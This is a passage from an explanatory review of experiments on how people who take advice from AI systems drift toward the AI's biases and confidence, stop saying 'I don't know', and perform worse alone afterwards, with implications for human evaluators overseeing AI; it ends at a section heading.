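Relying less on the model was not necessarily better either. A judge who detains someone never learns whether that person would have reoffended if released. Similarly, evaluators who reject a model's answer don't find out whether it was correct if nobody looks at it again.

Field data on experienced users of modern AI tools are scarce. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026) describes a study by Kahr and colleagues in which logistics professionals came to trust an AI system more over time, even though they recognised its imperfections. This is the opposite of what happened in the courts, but people who trust a system more do not necessarily rely on it more.

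### Why overseers often lack feedback

Reliance on a model tends to rise when feedback keeps confirming its advice, and to fall when people see errors or when the advice conflicts with their own aims. Without feedback, reliance has mostly stayed at its initial level, at least over a handful of conversations. Evaluators often work without feedback because developers who already had the correct answers would have less need of human judgment. Scalable oversight is meant for the tasks on which correct answers are hardest to obtain.

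People can sometimes judge an advisor without an answer key. Jones and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which participants did so, perhaps because some advice was plainly implausible or because they trusted advisors who confidently agreed with them. Agreement can be informative, but only if the evaluator is usually right. On yes-or-no questions, if the two make errors independently,

agreement rate = (evaluator's accuracy × assistant's accuracy) + (evaluator's error rate × assistant's error rate)

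An evaluator who is right 80% of the time will agree with a 90%-accurate assistant on 74% of items and with a 60%-accurate one on 56%, so the evaluator can identify the better assistant by how often they agree. An evaluator who is right half the time will agree with both on 50%. Agreement is therefore least useful for judging an assistant on the questions where evaluators most need help.

It can also mislead them if their errors are not independent of the assistant's. Suppose the same evaluator, who starts with a belief of 80% and S at 10, checks 100 more items. The assistant is wrong on 20 of them, but the evaluator notices only 10 of these errors and counts the other 90 items as successes. The formula now gives 98/110, or 89%, although the assistant's accuracy is still 80%. Trust could therefore grow over months of use without the assistant improving. Five conversations are too few to test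 whether this happens in practice.

Checking a sample of items against reliable answers would help, but small samples can miss rare errors. Suppose an assistant is wrong on 2% of items, and an evaluator checks a random 50 out of 1,000. The evaluator has about a 36% chance (0.98 to the power of 50) of seeing a perfect record, even though roughly 20 of the unchecked verdicts would be wrong. The students who abandoned a correct answer in 67% of cases had also seen a perfect record beforehand.

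## Do people's own first judgments drift toward the model's?

Long use of an assistant may change what evaluators think before they see its next verdict. The most direct test is to record their first answers over many rounds and see whether those answers move. Weight of advice and the switch rate can't show whether this change has happened.

The best-known test is *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024), a series of experiments with 1,401 participants. It found that people's first answers move toward an AI's, which improves them when the AI is accurate and worsens them when it is biased.

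### The faces experiment

Participants in the main experiment saw 12 faces for half a second and judged whether the group looked more sad or more happy on average. Each face was a computer blend of a sad and a happy expression, so the researchers knew the correct answer, which was "more sad" for exactly half of the groups. Fifty people who did the task alone answered "more sad" 53% of the time. Glickman and Sharot then trained a neural network on those 5,000 answers. The network classified new groups of faces as "more sad" 65% of the time.

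When Glickman and Sharot trained the network on correct answers, it got 96% right and showed almost no bias. Its bias grew when they trained it on participants' answers because those answers were inconsistent. Participants were right only 63% of the time, and a network can predict noisy answers more accurately by favoring the more common one. In an extreme case, they trained the network on random answers, 53% of which were "more sad", and it classified every group as sad. When they instead changed 3% of the correct answers to "more sad", the network's bias stayed at three percentage points. People who rate AI answers are often inconsistent too, so a model trained on their ratings could exaggerate a slight preference they share.

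A new group of 50 people first did 150 trials alone and answered "more sad" 49.9% of the time. In each of the next 300 trials, they gave a first answer, saw the network's answer and could then change their own. They switched in 33% of disagreements. Their first answers also changed, from 50.7% "more sad" in the first 50 of these trials to 61.4% in the last 50, about three quarters of the way from their baseline to the network's 65%. They could not have copied these first answers, because they gave each one before seeing the network's answer for that group of faces.

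When people practiced without the network, they began with a slight lean toward "more sad" and lost it after the first block. So the task itself is unlikely to have caused the later rise.

### Was it the advice or the AI label?

Glickman and Sharot repeated the experiment with human advice. A second set of people studied the original participants' answers, which had also been used to train the network, and then judged new faces. They answered "more sad" 55% of the time, so they had not amplified the bias. Another 50 participants then did the task with these people's answers as advice. In two further versions, the researchers swapped the labels, so some participants believed the network's answers came from a person and others believed human answers came from an AI.

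| Actual source | Label | First answers "more sad", first block | Last block | Switched when source disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network | AI | 50.7% | 61.4% | 33% |
| Network | Human | 50.5% | 55.3% | 17% |
| Human | AI | 49.0% | 54.6% | 32% |
| Human | Human | No significant change across blocks | No significant change across blocks | 11% |

Both the network's more biased answers and the AI label contributed to the drift. The label affected switching more than the biased answers did, and people switched at least about twice as often when they believed the advice came from an AI. But the two groups with swapped labels drifted by similar amounts (4.8 and 5.6 points), even though one switched almost twice as often as the other. An evaluator who rarely gives in to an assistant may therefore still pick up its tendencies.

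The experiment does not show whether participants came to see the faces differently. With only two possible answers, they may instead have begun to choose "sad" whenever they were unsure. They may also have tried to anticipate the network's answer, which they knew would appear a moment later. For oversight, a habit of choosing "sad" when unsure is as worrying as a change in perception, because the recorded verdicts are equally wrong. Anticipating the network's answer would be less worrying if people stopped doing it once they worked alone.

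The participants were not necessarily being unreasonable. They saw the network's answers but not the correct ones, and for all they knew, 65% of the groups really were sad. Glickman and Sharot accept that someone who believes an AI is better at a task can be perfectly rational in learning from it, even when that means learning its bias.

### Accurate, biased and noisy advice

In a second task, 120 participants answered on a scale. In each trial, they watched 100 moving dots for one second and estimated what percentage moved to the right. They did 30 trials alone and then 30 with each of three simple algorithms, in varying order. The first algorithm was always correct. The second gave estimates about 25 points too high on average. The third added random noise to the correct answer, with errors as large as the biased algorithm's but in both directions. Participants decided how much weight to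 give the algorithm before they saw its estimate, so they could rely only on their general impression of it.

With the biased algorithm, participants' own first estimates were 2.7 points too high on average, compared with 0.6 points when they worked alone. The noisy algorithm produced no detectable bias. Consistent errors in one direction thus biased people's judgment much more than random errors of the same size. Evaluators also most need to catch an assistant's consistent errors, such as always accepting a certain kind of weak argument.

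The drift was small compared with the algorithm's 25-point error, but it grew with exposure. Glickman and Sharot had 50 other people work with only the biased algorithm for five blocks. These participants' average bias was 5 points, and it increased by about one point per block.

Accurate advice helped people in the same way. The average error of their first estimates fell from 15.0 points when they worked alone to 13.5 when they worked with the accurate algorithm. In another follow-up, 50 people worked only with the accurate algorithm for five blocks. Their error fell by 3.6 points on average, and the improvement grew with each block.

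With the biased algorithm, participants' errors shifted to one side, but their average size did not detectably increase (14.7 points, compared with 15.0 at baseline). A manager who tracked only the average size of evaluators' errors could therefore miss such a shift.

Participants misjudged how the algorithms had affected them. They said the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, but the two had changed their judgments by similar amounts. They rated the biased algorithm's influence about the same as the noisy one's, although only the biased one had made their judgments more biased. Asking evaluators whether an assistant has affected their judgment is therefore unlikely to reveal drift.

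### What people learn from good advisors

Schultze and colleagues found even larger benefits in their three experiments with human advisors. In the first, described earlier, most of the benefit of advice on distances already appeared in students' first answers. In the second, 132 students estimated the weight of objects such as a hammer or an umbrella, which they could see but not touch. Three groups received estimates from the best, the middle or the worst of 61 earlier participants, and knew their advisor's rank. A fourth received no advice.

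| Advisor | Average error of first answers | Average error of final answers |
|---|---|---|
| Best of 61 | 84% | 62% |
| Middle of 61 | 120% | 115% |
| None | 199% | 201% |
| Worst of 61 | 235% | 248% |

The two better advisors improved first answers significantly. The worst advisor's group did somewhat worse than students without advice, but that difference could be due to chance.

The third experiment again used distances and tested whether students needed to know that their advisor was good. Students with the best of 76 advisors cut the error of their first answers from roughly 62% to 34%, and 84% of them improved. Knowing the advisor's rank made no significant difference. Students could apparently recognise useful advice, or at least learn from it, without being told it was good.

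Further analysis by Schultze and colleagues suggests that advice mostly improves people's sense of scale, such as whether European capitals tend to be hundreds or thousands of kilometres apart. Their mistakes in ordering particular distances stayed about the same. The biased dots algorithm also raised people's judgments overall. If rating work follows this pattern, an evaluator with a lenient assistant might still rank ten answers as before but pass more of them.

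Schultze and colleagues' worst advisors did no significant harm, probably because absurd estimates are easy to spot. Glickman and Sharot's biased algorithm made more plausible mistakes, since people who have watched moving dots for one second can't easily tell that an estimate is 25 points too high. Schultze and colleagues warn that poor but plausible advice might harm later judgments, especially on difficult tasks where the judge knows little.

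### Learning from a model and inheriting its bias

When people adjust their own judgments toward a model's answers, they learn from it where the answers are right and inherit its bias where the answers are systematically wrong. They may be unable to tell for themselves which is happening.

*Exposure to AI models may improve clinical efficiency and care*, an account from the hospital SickKids, describes how a clinician, Rickard, who worked on a model for hydronephrosis (swelling of the kidney), began to anticipate its predictions without consulting it. The research team called this "induced belief revision" and judged that it had benefited patients. This is a single case with no comparison group. The hospital also classes the effect as a bias, since an intuition copied from a model would include the model's mistakes.

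Taking advice from a model that is usually right but consistently wrong about one kind of case can make an evaluator more accurate overall but worse at catching that model's mistakes. Suppose an assistant makes 60 mistakes in 1,000 verdicts, all of them approvals of answers with invented citations. An evaluator working alone gets 150 verdicts wrong but catches 45 of the assistant's 60 mistakes. After a year with the assistant, the evaluator gets only 90 wrong in their own first judgments, but catches only 15 of the 60. Their accuracy has risen from 85% to 91%, while the number of the assistant's mistakes they miss has tripled from 15 to 45.

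### Does the bias last when the model is gone?

In Glickman and Sharot's faces and dots tasks, people gave their first answers while they were still working with the AI. In an earlier study, *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, Vicente and Matute (2023) tested people after switching the AI off. Participants played clinicians who checked tissue samples for an invented disease. Each sample was a square of dark and light cells, and participants had to decide which colour was more common. The simulated AI always misclassified samples with 40% dark and 60% light cells but classified all the others correctly, so it was right 83% of the time in the first two experiments.

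The task was easy, and people without the AI got about 6% of the 40/60 samples wrong. In the second experiment, 100 participants classified 60 samples with the AI's recommendation on the screen and another 25 without it. A comparison group of 99 worked alone throughout. In the third experiment, 197 people classified 40 samples with the AI and 40 without it, and the order of the two sets varied.

| Experiment and group | Errors on 40/60 samples, first phase | Second phase |
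|---|---|---|
| Second: AI, then alone | 35% | 18% |
| Second: alone throughout | 6% | 5% |
| Third: AI, then alone | 37% | 33% |
| Third: alone, then AI | 7% | 37% |

Participants who had worked with the AI kept making its mistake after the researchers switched it off. Their error rate was then 18%, compared with 5% for people who had never had the AI. That gap is a better measure of carry-over than the fall from 35% to 18%. The 35% includes the immediate influence of a recommendation on the screen, which ended when the recommendations stopped, so the fall does not necessarily mean that the bias was fading. In the third experiment, errors did not fall significantly after the AI was switched off or change detectably over the 40 unaided samples. It is unclear why the bias persisted more strongly there.

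Vicente and Matute suggest that participants may have been slow to return to careful checking after relying on the AI, or may have learned a new rule from it. The pattern of errors favours the second explanation. Careless people should also have misjudged samples with 60% dark cells, which were just as close to the dividing line, but participants who had used the AI got only about 1–2% of these wrong. They also extended the AI's mistake to new samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells, putting more of them in the category it had wrongly favoured than participants who had not used it (2.9 out of 5 against 2.2 in the second experiment, and 3.7 against 2.7 in the third). Whether people also become worse at a task after relying on AI is a separate question.

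Practising alone first did not stop people from following the AI. In the third experiment, participants who had classified 40 samples by themselves with few errors still followed the AI on 37% of the 40/60 samples once it began to advise them. About 81% of participants in that experiment noticed that the AI made mistakes, but this was not enough to prevent its influence either.

The same researchers have since replicated the effect. In the third experiment of *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026), 243 people did a version of the task in which the AI was always wrong about samples with 60% dark cells. After the AI was switched off, people who had used it without any warning misjudged 24% of these samples, while people who had never used it misjudged 6%. Most of the people who had used the AI said they had seen it make errors, and on average they put its error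 rate at about 20%, close to the true 17%. Knowing roughly how often it was wrong did not stop them from repeating its mistake. People who were given a general warning at the start that AI can be biased or mistaken misjudged 15% of the samples, but the difference from the unwarned group was not statistically significant.

These results make it less likely that people in the faces experiment were only trying to predict the network's next answer, because Vicente and Matute's participants had no next answer to predict. But the unaided trials came directly after the assisted ones, and a test in the same session can't establish the influence "in the long term" that Vicente and Matute's 2023 paper describes.

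### Can exposure alone change people's judgments?

People may pick up a model's bias even without receiving its advice on particular cases. Glickman and Sharot asked Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, for portraits of financial managers, and 85% of the results showed White men. In the United States, only about 44% of financial managers are men of any race. In an experiment, 100 participants repeatedly saw photographs of six people of different race and gender and chose who was most likely to be a financial manager. Some then viewed the generated portraits, three at a time for a second and a half, and repeated the task. They chose the White man 32% of the time before seeing the portraits and 38% afterwards. A control group that saw abstract patterns instead went from 28% to 27%.

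The result suggests that an evaluator who only reads a model's output all day could also absorb its assumptions. But the evidence is weaker than in the faces task. The question has no clear correct answer, and participants knew that the portraits showed AI-generated financial managers, so some may have guessed the purpose of the experiment. The control group saw no portraits of managers. Showing them a balanced set would have better tested whether the generator's bias caused the change.

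Other results on AI bias do not show whether people's own first judgments drift toward the model's. *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction* (Allan, Azcona and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments in which 782 people chose character traits to describe strangers in photographs. Stereotyped recommendations, presented as coming from an AI, made people's choices more stereotyped than before, while recommendations that went against the stereotypes reversed people's usual bias. But participants chose with the recommendations on the screen, so the experiments measured how advice influences the present answer, not what people would later choose without it.

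Drift does not appear in every experiment. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) tested how people use an AI's "over 21" or "under 21" recommendations about images. Participants received no feedback, and as a group they showed no learning over time. This average could hide individuals who moved in opposite directions, but the result is a reason not to assume that repeated advice always changes people.

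### When does repetition lead to full convergence?

A simple model can show how small changes add up. It is only an illustration, and none of the experiments above measured its parameters. Let b be an evaluator's current belief, such as the score they would give to a typical answer of some kind. Let a be the score the assistant gives, and b0 the score that the evaluator's own evidence supports. Each round changes the belief as follows:

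new b = b + L(a − b) + K(b0 − b)

L is the share of the remaining distance that the evaluator moves toward the assistant in each round. K is the strength of the pull back toward their own evidence, for example from reading the answers closely. Both are small positive numbers or zero. If they stay constant, the belief settles where the two pulls cancel out:

endpoint = (L × a + K × b0) / (L + K)

The table shows an evaluator whose own evidence supports a score of 40, with an assistant that gives 80 and an L of 0.05.

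| Pull back to own evidence | Score after 20 rounds | After 100 rounds | Endpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (K = 0) | 66 | 80 | 80 |
| A quarter of L (K = 0.0125) | 63 | 72 | 72 |
| Equal to L (K = 0.05) | 58 | 60 | 60 |
| Four times L (K = 0.2) | 48 | 48 | 48 |

With no pull back, 95% of the gap between the evaluator's score and the assistant's remains after each round, so 36% remains after 20 rounds (0.95^20). With enough repetition the gap closes however small L is, and halving L only delays this. Any steady pull back K stops the drift short of the assistant's score, and if K equals L, the drift stops halfway. So repetition alone leads to full convergence only if evaluators' own evidence no longer corrects them at all.

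Whether a high K is desirable depends on whether the assistant or the evaluator is right. If the correct score is 80, the evaluator with no pull back learns the most, but if it is 40, that evaluator adopts the assistant's entire error.

The faces experiment is consistent with very small steps. With K at zero, an L of about 0.005 would close three quarters of the gap by the middle of the last block. But the experiment was too short to show where the drift would have ended. Participants may have been heading for the network's 65%, or levelling off at a little over 61% because what they saw in the faces limited the drift.

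Real people will also differ from the model. L is probably not constant, since people seem to learn little from advice they recognise as absurd. An assistant's errors vary from item to item, and the dots experiment suggests that errors in both directions largely cancel out. The model is most relevant when the assistant has a consistent bias, such as leniency toward confident answers. Evaluators who use the same assistant would then all drift toward the same bias, which would make their agreement weaker evidence that they are right.

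In the model, when the advice stops, L becomes zero and only the pull back remains. With K at 0.05, half of the drift is gone after about 14 rounds, and with K at 0.01, after about 69. Setting K to zero, which allows complete convergence, also makes the drift permanent. Glickman and Sharot leave open how long the bias lasts in practice. Schultze and colleagues did not test how long their students' improvement lasted, but they expect it to be fairly stable, because people have no reason to readjust until they learn that the advice was wrong.

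## Does a model's confidence carry over to the people it advises?

Evaluators may adopt a model's confidence as well as its answers. This matters for oversight because confident evaluators are less likely to recheck their first judgment or escalate the item to an expert. They are also more likely to overrule an assistant that disagrees with them.

Suppose evaluators escalate every verdict they are less than 70% sure of to an expert. Out of 1,000 verdicts, they are 65% sure of 200, and 70 of those are wrong. The expert reviews all 200, including the 70 mistakes. If working with an assistant makes the evaluators 10 percentage points more confident without changing their verdicts, they will be 75% sure of the same 200 and escalate none of them, so the expert will see none of the 70 mistakes.

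### Measuring confidence against accuracy

People are well calibrated if their confidence matches how often they are right, so that about 80% of the answers they are 80% sure of are correct. The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort answers into groups by stated confidence, find the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each group, and average the gaps:

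ECE = sum over groups of (share of answers in the group × size of the gap)

Suppose an evaluator gives 50 verdicts with 60% confidence and gets 30 right, then gives 50 with 90% confidence and gets 35 right. Accuracy is 60% in the first group and 70% in the second, so the gaps between confidence and accuracy are zero and 20 points. The ECE is 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 20 = 10 points. An underconfident evaluator could have the same score, because the formula uses only the size of each gap, not its direction.

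Good calibration is not enough for deciding what to escalate. An evaluator who is 80% sure of every verdict and right about 80% of them has an expected calibration error (ECE) of zero, but their confidence doesn't help identify which verdicts are wrong. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) therefore also measures discrimination, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

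### The confidence alignment experiment

Psychologists have found that when people make decisions together, their confidence levels become more similar. *As Confidence Aligns* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the same happens when people make decisions with an AI. The 270 participants read eight facts about a person, such as age, occupation and years of education, and predicted whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. They used a slider to give both their prediction and their confidence in it, from 51% to 100%.

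Participants made 40 predictions alone, then 40 with an AI, then another 40 alone. In the middle stage, they gave their own prediction and confidence before seeing the AI's. The AI was a simple statistical model that got 32 of its 40 predictions (80%) right and displayed an average confidence of 80.4%, so it was close to well calibrated overall. Without its help, participants were right about 64% of the time.

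At each stage, Li and colleagues measured the gap between each participant's average confidence and the AI's 80.4%. The table shows how much this gap had shrunk since the first stage, in standard deviations.

| Participants | While working with the AI | After the AI was gone |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| Without ground-truth feedback | 0.53 | 0.41 |
| With ground-truth feedback | 0.32 | 0.18 (not significant) |

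Participants' confidence moved towards the AI's, but their accuracy did not change significantly between stages. When participants received no feedback, most of the change in confidence lasted after the AI was gone. Feedback probably weakened the effect because it reminded participants how often they were wrong.

The AI's role made no detectable difference to how much participants' confidence moved towards the AI's. For some participants, the AI was an advisor and they made the final decision. For others, it was a peer, and the more confident of the two decided. A third group supervised the AI and watched its prediction automatically become final. Even this group's confidence moved towards the AI's, although they made no joint decision with it.

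An important weakness of the experiment is that nobody worked alone throughout. Most participants started less confident than the AI, so if practice simply made people more confident, their averages would also have moved towards the AI's 80.4%. Li and colleagues point out that some participants who started above the AI's level came down, but people with unusually high scores on a first measurement tend to score closer to average on a second one anyway. A stronger test would give some participants an AI that was only 60% confident and see whether their confidence fell. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026), a review of AI's effects on self-assessment, calls the transfer of confidence from AI to people a "robust mechanism", but this experiment's design can't support that claim.

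### Effects on calibration and reliance

Moving towards the AI's level of confidence can help or harm a person's calibration, depending on where they start. In the middle stage, 201 of the 270 participants were overconfident but less confident than the AI. If someone in this position is right 64% of the time and 72% confident, moving up to 78% widens the gap between their confidence and accuracy from 8 points to 14. Another 25 participants were overconfident and more confident than the AI, so moving towards it improved their calibration. The remaining 44 were underconfident, and becoming more confident could help them until their confidence matched their accuracy.

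Li and colleagues also report that more accurate participants were slightly more confident in the first stage (a correlation of 0.17), but not detectably so in the second (0.06) or third (0.03). They take this as a sign of poorer calibration. The evidence is weak, because the first correlation was already small and participants differed little in accuracy. The correlation also compares people with one another, so it does not show whether individuals became worse at telling their own right answers from their wrong ones.

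When the AI was an advisor, participants with poorer calibration (a higher ECE) rejected its correct predictions more often and followed its wrong ones less often. Most of them were overconfident, and people who feel sure of their own answers tend to keep them. Their final decisions were less accurate on average because the AI was right more often than they were. If these correlations reflect cause and effect, an evaluator who picks up an assistant's confidence could overrule it more often, which would help only on the items where the assistant was wrong.

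Among participants with an AI advisor, average confidence was even closer to the AI's in final answers than in first answers, differing by 3.0 points rather than 7.9. The difference was smallest when the final answer agreed with the AI's.

However, agreement in average confidence is a coarse measure. Suppose an assistant is 90% sure of its verdicts on code and 70% sure of its verdicts on law, while an evaluator is 70% sure about code and 90% sure about law. With equal numbers of each, both average 80%, but the evaluator is still sceptical where the assistant is most certain. Another evaluator could become confident about the same items as the assistant without any change in the evaluator's average. That would be worse for oversight, and the measure used by Li and colleagues would not detect it.

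### Confidence in answers from language models

In the income experiment, the AI's stated confidence roughly matched its accuracy. Language models have often been much worse calibrated. *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested several models that are now old on reasoning questions. The three most accurate models were right on 63–73% of the questions but stated an average confidence of 86–95%. People were right on 66% and stated 70% confidence.

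Sun and colleagues then had people answer questions, see one of these three models' answers and revise their own. A control group could revise without seeing any model's answer, so the comparison is cleaner than in the income experiment. Seeing a model's answer made people 6 to 7 points more accurate but raised their confidence even more. Their overconfidence started at about 4 points and grew by 4.2 points if they saw only the answer and by 7.6 if they also saw the model's stated confidence. Seeing the stated confidence did not significantly improve their accuracy.

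When a model's confidence was between 80% and 90%, which was low for these models, seeing its answer did not make people more accurate, but their overconfidence grew by 13 points. It grew by 16 points if they also saw the model's confidence figure.

An evaluator can reasonably become somewhat more confident when a capable model agrees with them. If the evaluator and the model are each right on 80% of yes-or-no questions and make errors independently, they agree on 68% of questions and are both right on 64%. An answer they agree on is therefore correct 94% of the time (0.64/0.68). But if they are wrong on exactly the same questions, the evaluator should remain 80% sure when the model agrees.

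Most assistants express confidence in words rather than percentages, and people also treat longer responses as more reliable. Steyvers and colleagues asked people to read explanations written by older language models and estimate the chance that each answer was right. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. At this task, people reading the models' ordinary explanations scored about 0.59 to 0.60, while the models' internal probabilities scored 0.75 to 0.78. The internal probabilities therefore contained useful information about reliability that the explanations did not convey.

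People responded to phrases such as "I am not sure". In a reanalysis that kept only explanations whose wording matched the model's internal confidence, people's calibration and discrimination both improved. Their own answers did not become more accurate, probably because they lacked the knowledge to find better ones. An evaluator who lacks that knowledge can still escalate the item.

### Does the extra confidence last?

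In two experiments, reported in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025) found no lasting change in people's confidence in themselves. They asked people to plan four events, such as a camping trip and an office recruitment day. In the first study, 200 participants could request a plan written by GPT-4, and did so for 81% of events. They asked more often when they had little confidence in themselves or a lot in the AI. Evaluators may therefore consult an assistant less if it makes them more confident in themselves, and more if they grow more confident in it.

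The second study randomly assigned 300 people to receive AI plans for the second and third events or to work alone throughout. Average self-confidence after those events did not differ between the groups. Among people who received advice, however, confidence afterwards depended slightly less on confidence beforehand, which suggests that the advice reassured only those who had felt unsure. This is a narrower claim than Colombatto and colleagues' conclusion that the advice raised people's confidence in themselves. Confidence in the AI did rise. By the fourth event, which everyone planned alone, the advice made no detectable difference to people's confidence in themselves or in the AI.

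This is limited evidence against carry-over, because participants received advice only twice and the events were quite different from one another. Evaluators' work is closer to the income experiment, in which people made 40 similar predictions with the AI and saw a confidence figure each time.

The advice also affected what participants overlooked. The researchers had secretly removed three important steps from each AI plan. People who received these plans wrote more complete plans overall, but included 18% of the removed steps, while people who worked alone included 25%. In both groups, participants who felt more confident beforehand included more of these steps, so self-confidence was still a useful signal in this task.

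*The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) reports the other null result. Some participants used an AI that sometimes declined to answer, but this did not detectably change how confident they later were in their own answers before seeing advice. Using an AI that sometimes declines to answer may therefore not be enough to make people doubt themselves more.

### When people stop saying "I don't know"

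For an evaluator, saying "I don't know" is often the first step towards getting help. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) found that people rarely say it when an AI offers them an answer. In five experiments, 3,132 people were asked six questions about films and could always decline to answer. Some could consult an AI or, in the last experiment, saw its answer automatically.

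The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* presents the best-known results together, but they come from different parts of the research.

| Measure | Without AI | With AI | Where the figures come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I don't know" answers | 44% | 3% | Second experiment, 310 people |
| Correct answers | 27.5% | 9.2% | All groups with no money at stake |
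| Average confidence | 29.6% | 75.9% | Third experiment, groups with no money at stake |

In the third experiment, where the confidence figures come from, "I don't know" answers fell from 17% to 1%. Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that asking people to rate their confidence may have encouraged them to guess.

The fall in accuracy is weak evidence about AI in general, because the researchers chose questions that the AI would get wrong. They asked about small visual details that people seldom describe online, such as the colour of a turtle in an animated film. They also used Step 3.5 Flash, which got these questions wrong almost every time. Stronger models, including GPT-5.5, all failed the hardest question but often got the others right.

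In the third experiment, people without AI were right 28% of the time and 30% confident, so their average confidence roughly matched their accuracy. People with AI were right 10% of the time and 76% confident, so a reviewer could not have used their confidence to find their mistakes.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that people who were willing to answer cannot have been sensibly relying on a good tool, because the advice was usually wrong. But participants probably did not know that the AI was bad at these questions. Someone who has found AI reliable on other topics might reasonably trust it about a film. No one has tested whether people stop saying "I don't know" to the same extent when the advice is usually right. If they do, it might often be an improvement, since they would be replacing a non-answer with a correct one.

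Financial stakes made people somewhat more careful. In the last experiment, some participants gained 10 cents for a correct answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for "I don't know". Among those who saw the AI's answers, these stakes raised "I don't know" answers from 1% to 7% and correct answers from 7% to 14%. The other 79% of their answers were wrong, and they lost an average of about 6.5 cents per question. People with the same stakes but no AI answered "I don't know" to 39% of questions and lost an average of less than a cent per question. None of the experiments tested people after taking the AI away, so they cannot show whether people remain less willing to admit ignorance when they work alone.

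### Adopting answers without scrutiny

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) call adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny "cognitive surrender". They ran three experiments with 1,372 people, using seven puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. Participants could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o, now an old model. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the correct answer on some puzzles and the tempting wrong one on others.

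In the first experiment, people without the chatbot solved 46% of the puzzles. People with access to it solved 71% when it was set to be right and 32% when it was set to be wrong. They consulted it on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed its correct answers 93% of the time and its wrong answers 80% of the time.

The 80% figure overstates how often people gave up good judgment. Many people would have given the chatbot's wrong answer anyway, and those who consulted the chatbot may have been the least sure of their own answers. The drop in accuracy from 46% to 32% is a better measure of the harm.

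Access to the chatbot raised people's overall confidence from 65% to 77%. Part of this increase was justified because their accuracy also rose, to about 51% across both kinds of puzzle. Overconfidence therefore grew less than confidence did, from about 20 points to 26. Participants who happened to receive more wrong answers were not significantly less confident.

Time pressure, which evaluators often face, did not clearly make people less selective. In the second experiment, a 30-second limit lowered accuracy, but participants with the limit followed wrong answers about as often as those without it (72% and 75%). Payment and feedback together had a larger effect. In the third experiment, participants who earned money for correct answers and learned after each puzzle whether they were right rejected 42% of wrong answers, compared with 20% in the control group. Shaw and Nave introduced payment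 and feedback together, so the experiment cannot show which helped.

The third experiment also recorded confidence separately for each puzzle. People were more often right when they felt more confident, but their average confidence was about the same whether the chatbot was set to be right or wrong. A rule that sends low-confidence verdicts to an expert would therefore catch some of an evaluator's mistakes, but it would probably not send more verdicts when the assistant was wrong.

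## Do people judge worse without the model after working with it?

In randomized experiments, people who have just worked with an AI often do somewhat worse alone than people who never had it. In several of these experiments, they did worse because they had learned less, not because they had lost a skill. Suppose two evaluators each catch 70% of bad answers at first. After a month, the one who worked alone catches 80%, while the one who worked with an AI catches 75% when tested without it. The second evaluator has improved by 5 points instead of the 10 that working alone would have brought.

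Evaluators' unaided performance matters even if they rarely have to work without an assistant, because they need skill of their own to notice when the assistant is wrong.

### Taking the AI away without warning

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomized experiments with 1,222 people. In the first, participants worked on 15 fraction problems. One group had an assistant based on GPT-5 for the first 12 problems, then lost it without warning for the last three. The researchers had given the assistant the solutions, so participants could get an answer by typing "answer?". The control group worked alone throughout. Anyone could skip a problem, and pay did not depend on correct answers.

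The second experiment repeated this with a short test beforehand, and the third used reading comprehension questions from practice material for the SAT, a US college entrance exam. The table shows results on the last three problems, when nobody had AI.

| Experiment | Solved, after AI | Solved, never had AI | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, fractions | 57% | 73% | 20% | 11% |
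| Second, fractions | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% (difference not significant) |
| Third, reading | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The 16-point gap in the first experiment is probably too large. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people with the assistant could pass this check by copying its answers. The rule removed 25% of the control group and only 3% of the AI group, so more weak participants remained in the AI group. In the second experiment, the researchers excluded people based on a pretest instead, which removed similar shares of both groups (12% and 13%), and the gap was 6 points. They also gave the control group a sidebar of worked examples and removed it when the AI group lost the assistant, so the change of screen does not explain the difference.

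Skipping accounts for only part of the lower scores. In the second experiment, the AI group solved about 79% of the problems they attempted, compared with 83% for the control group. The figures were 71% and 82% in the first experiment, and 83% and 90% in the third. The remaining gap could reflect weaker skill or less effort on the problems people attempted.

### Asking for answers and asking for hints

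After the second experiment, people in the AI group reported how they had mainly used the assistant.

| Use of the assistant | Share of AI group | Solved without AI | Change since the test beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| To get answers | 61% | 65% | −10 points |
| For hints or clarification | 27% | 76% | +5 points |
| Not at all | 12% | 89% | +11 points |
| Control group | – | 77% | +1 point |

People who asked for answers also skipped 13% of the final problems, compared with 5% for those who asked for hints. The harm therefore seems concentrated among people who had the assistant solve problems for them.

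But Liu and colleagues let people choose how to use the assistant, so the groups may have differed from the start. In the table, people who ignored the assistant had much the same experience as the control group, yet their solve rate on the final problems was 12 points higher. They were probably more able or more determined. The groups scored similarly on a test beforehand, but its three easy problems could have missed such differences. People who asked for hints may likewise have done well because they tend to want to understand problems. A firmer test would randomly give some people an assistant that offers only hints.

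### Learning to program with AI help

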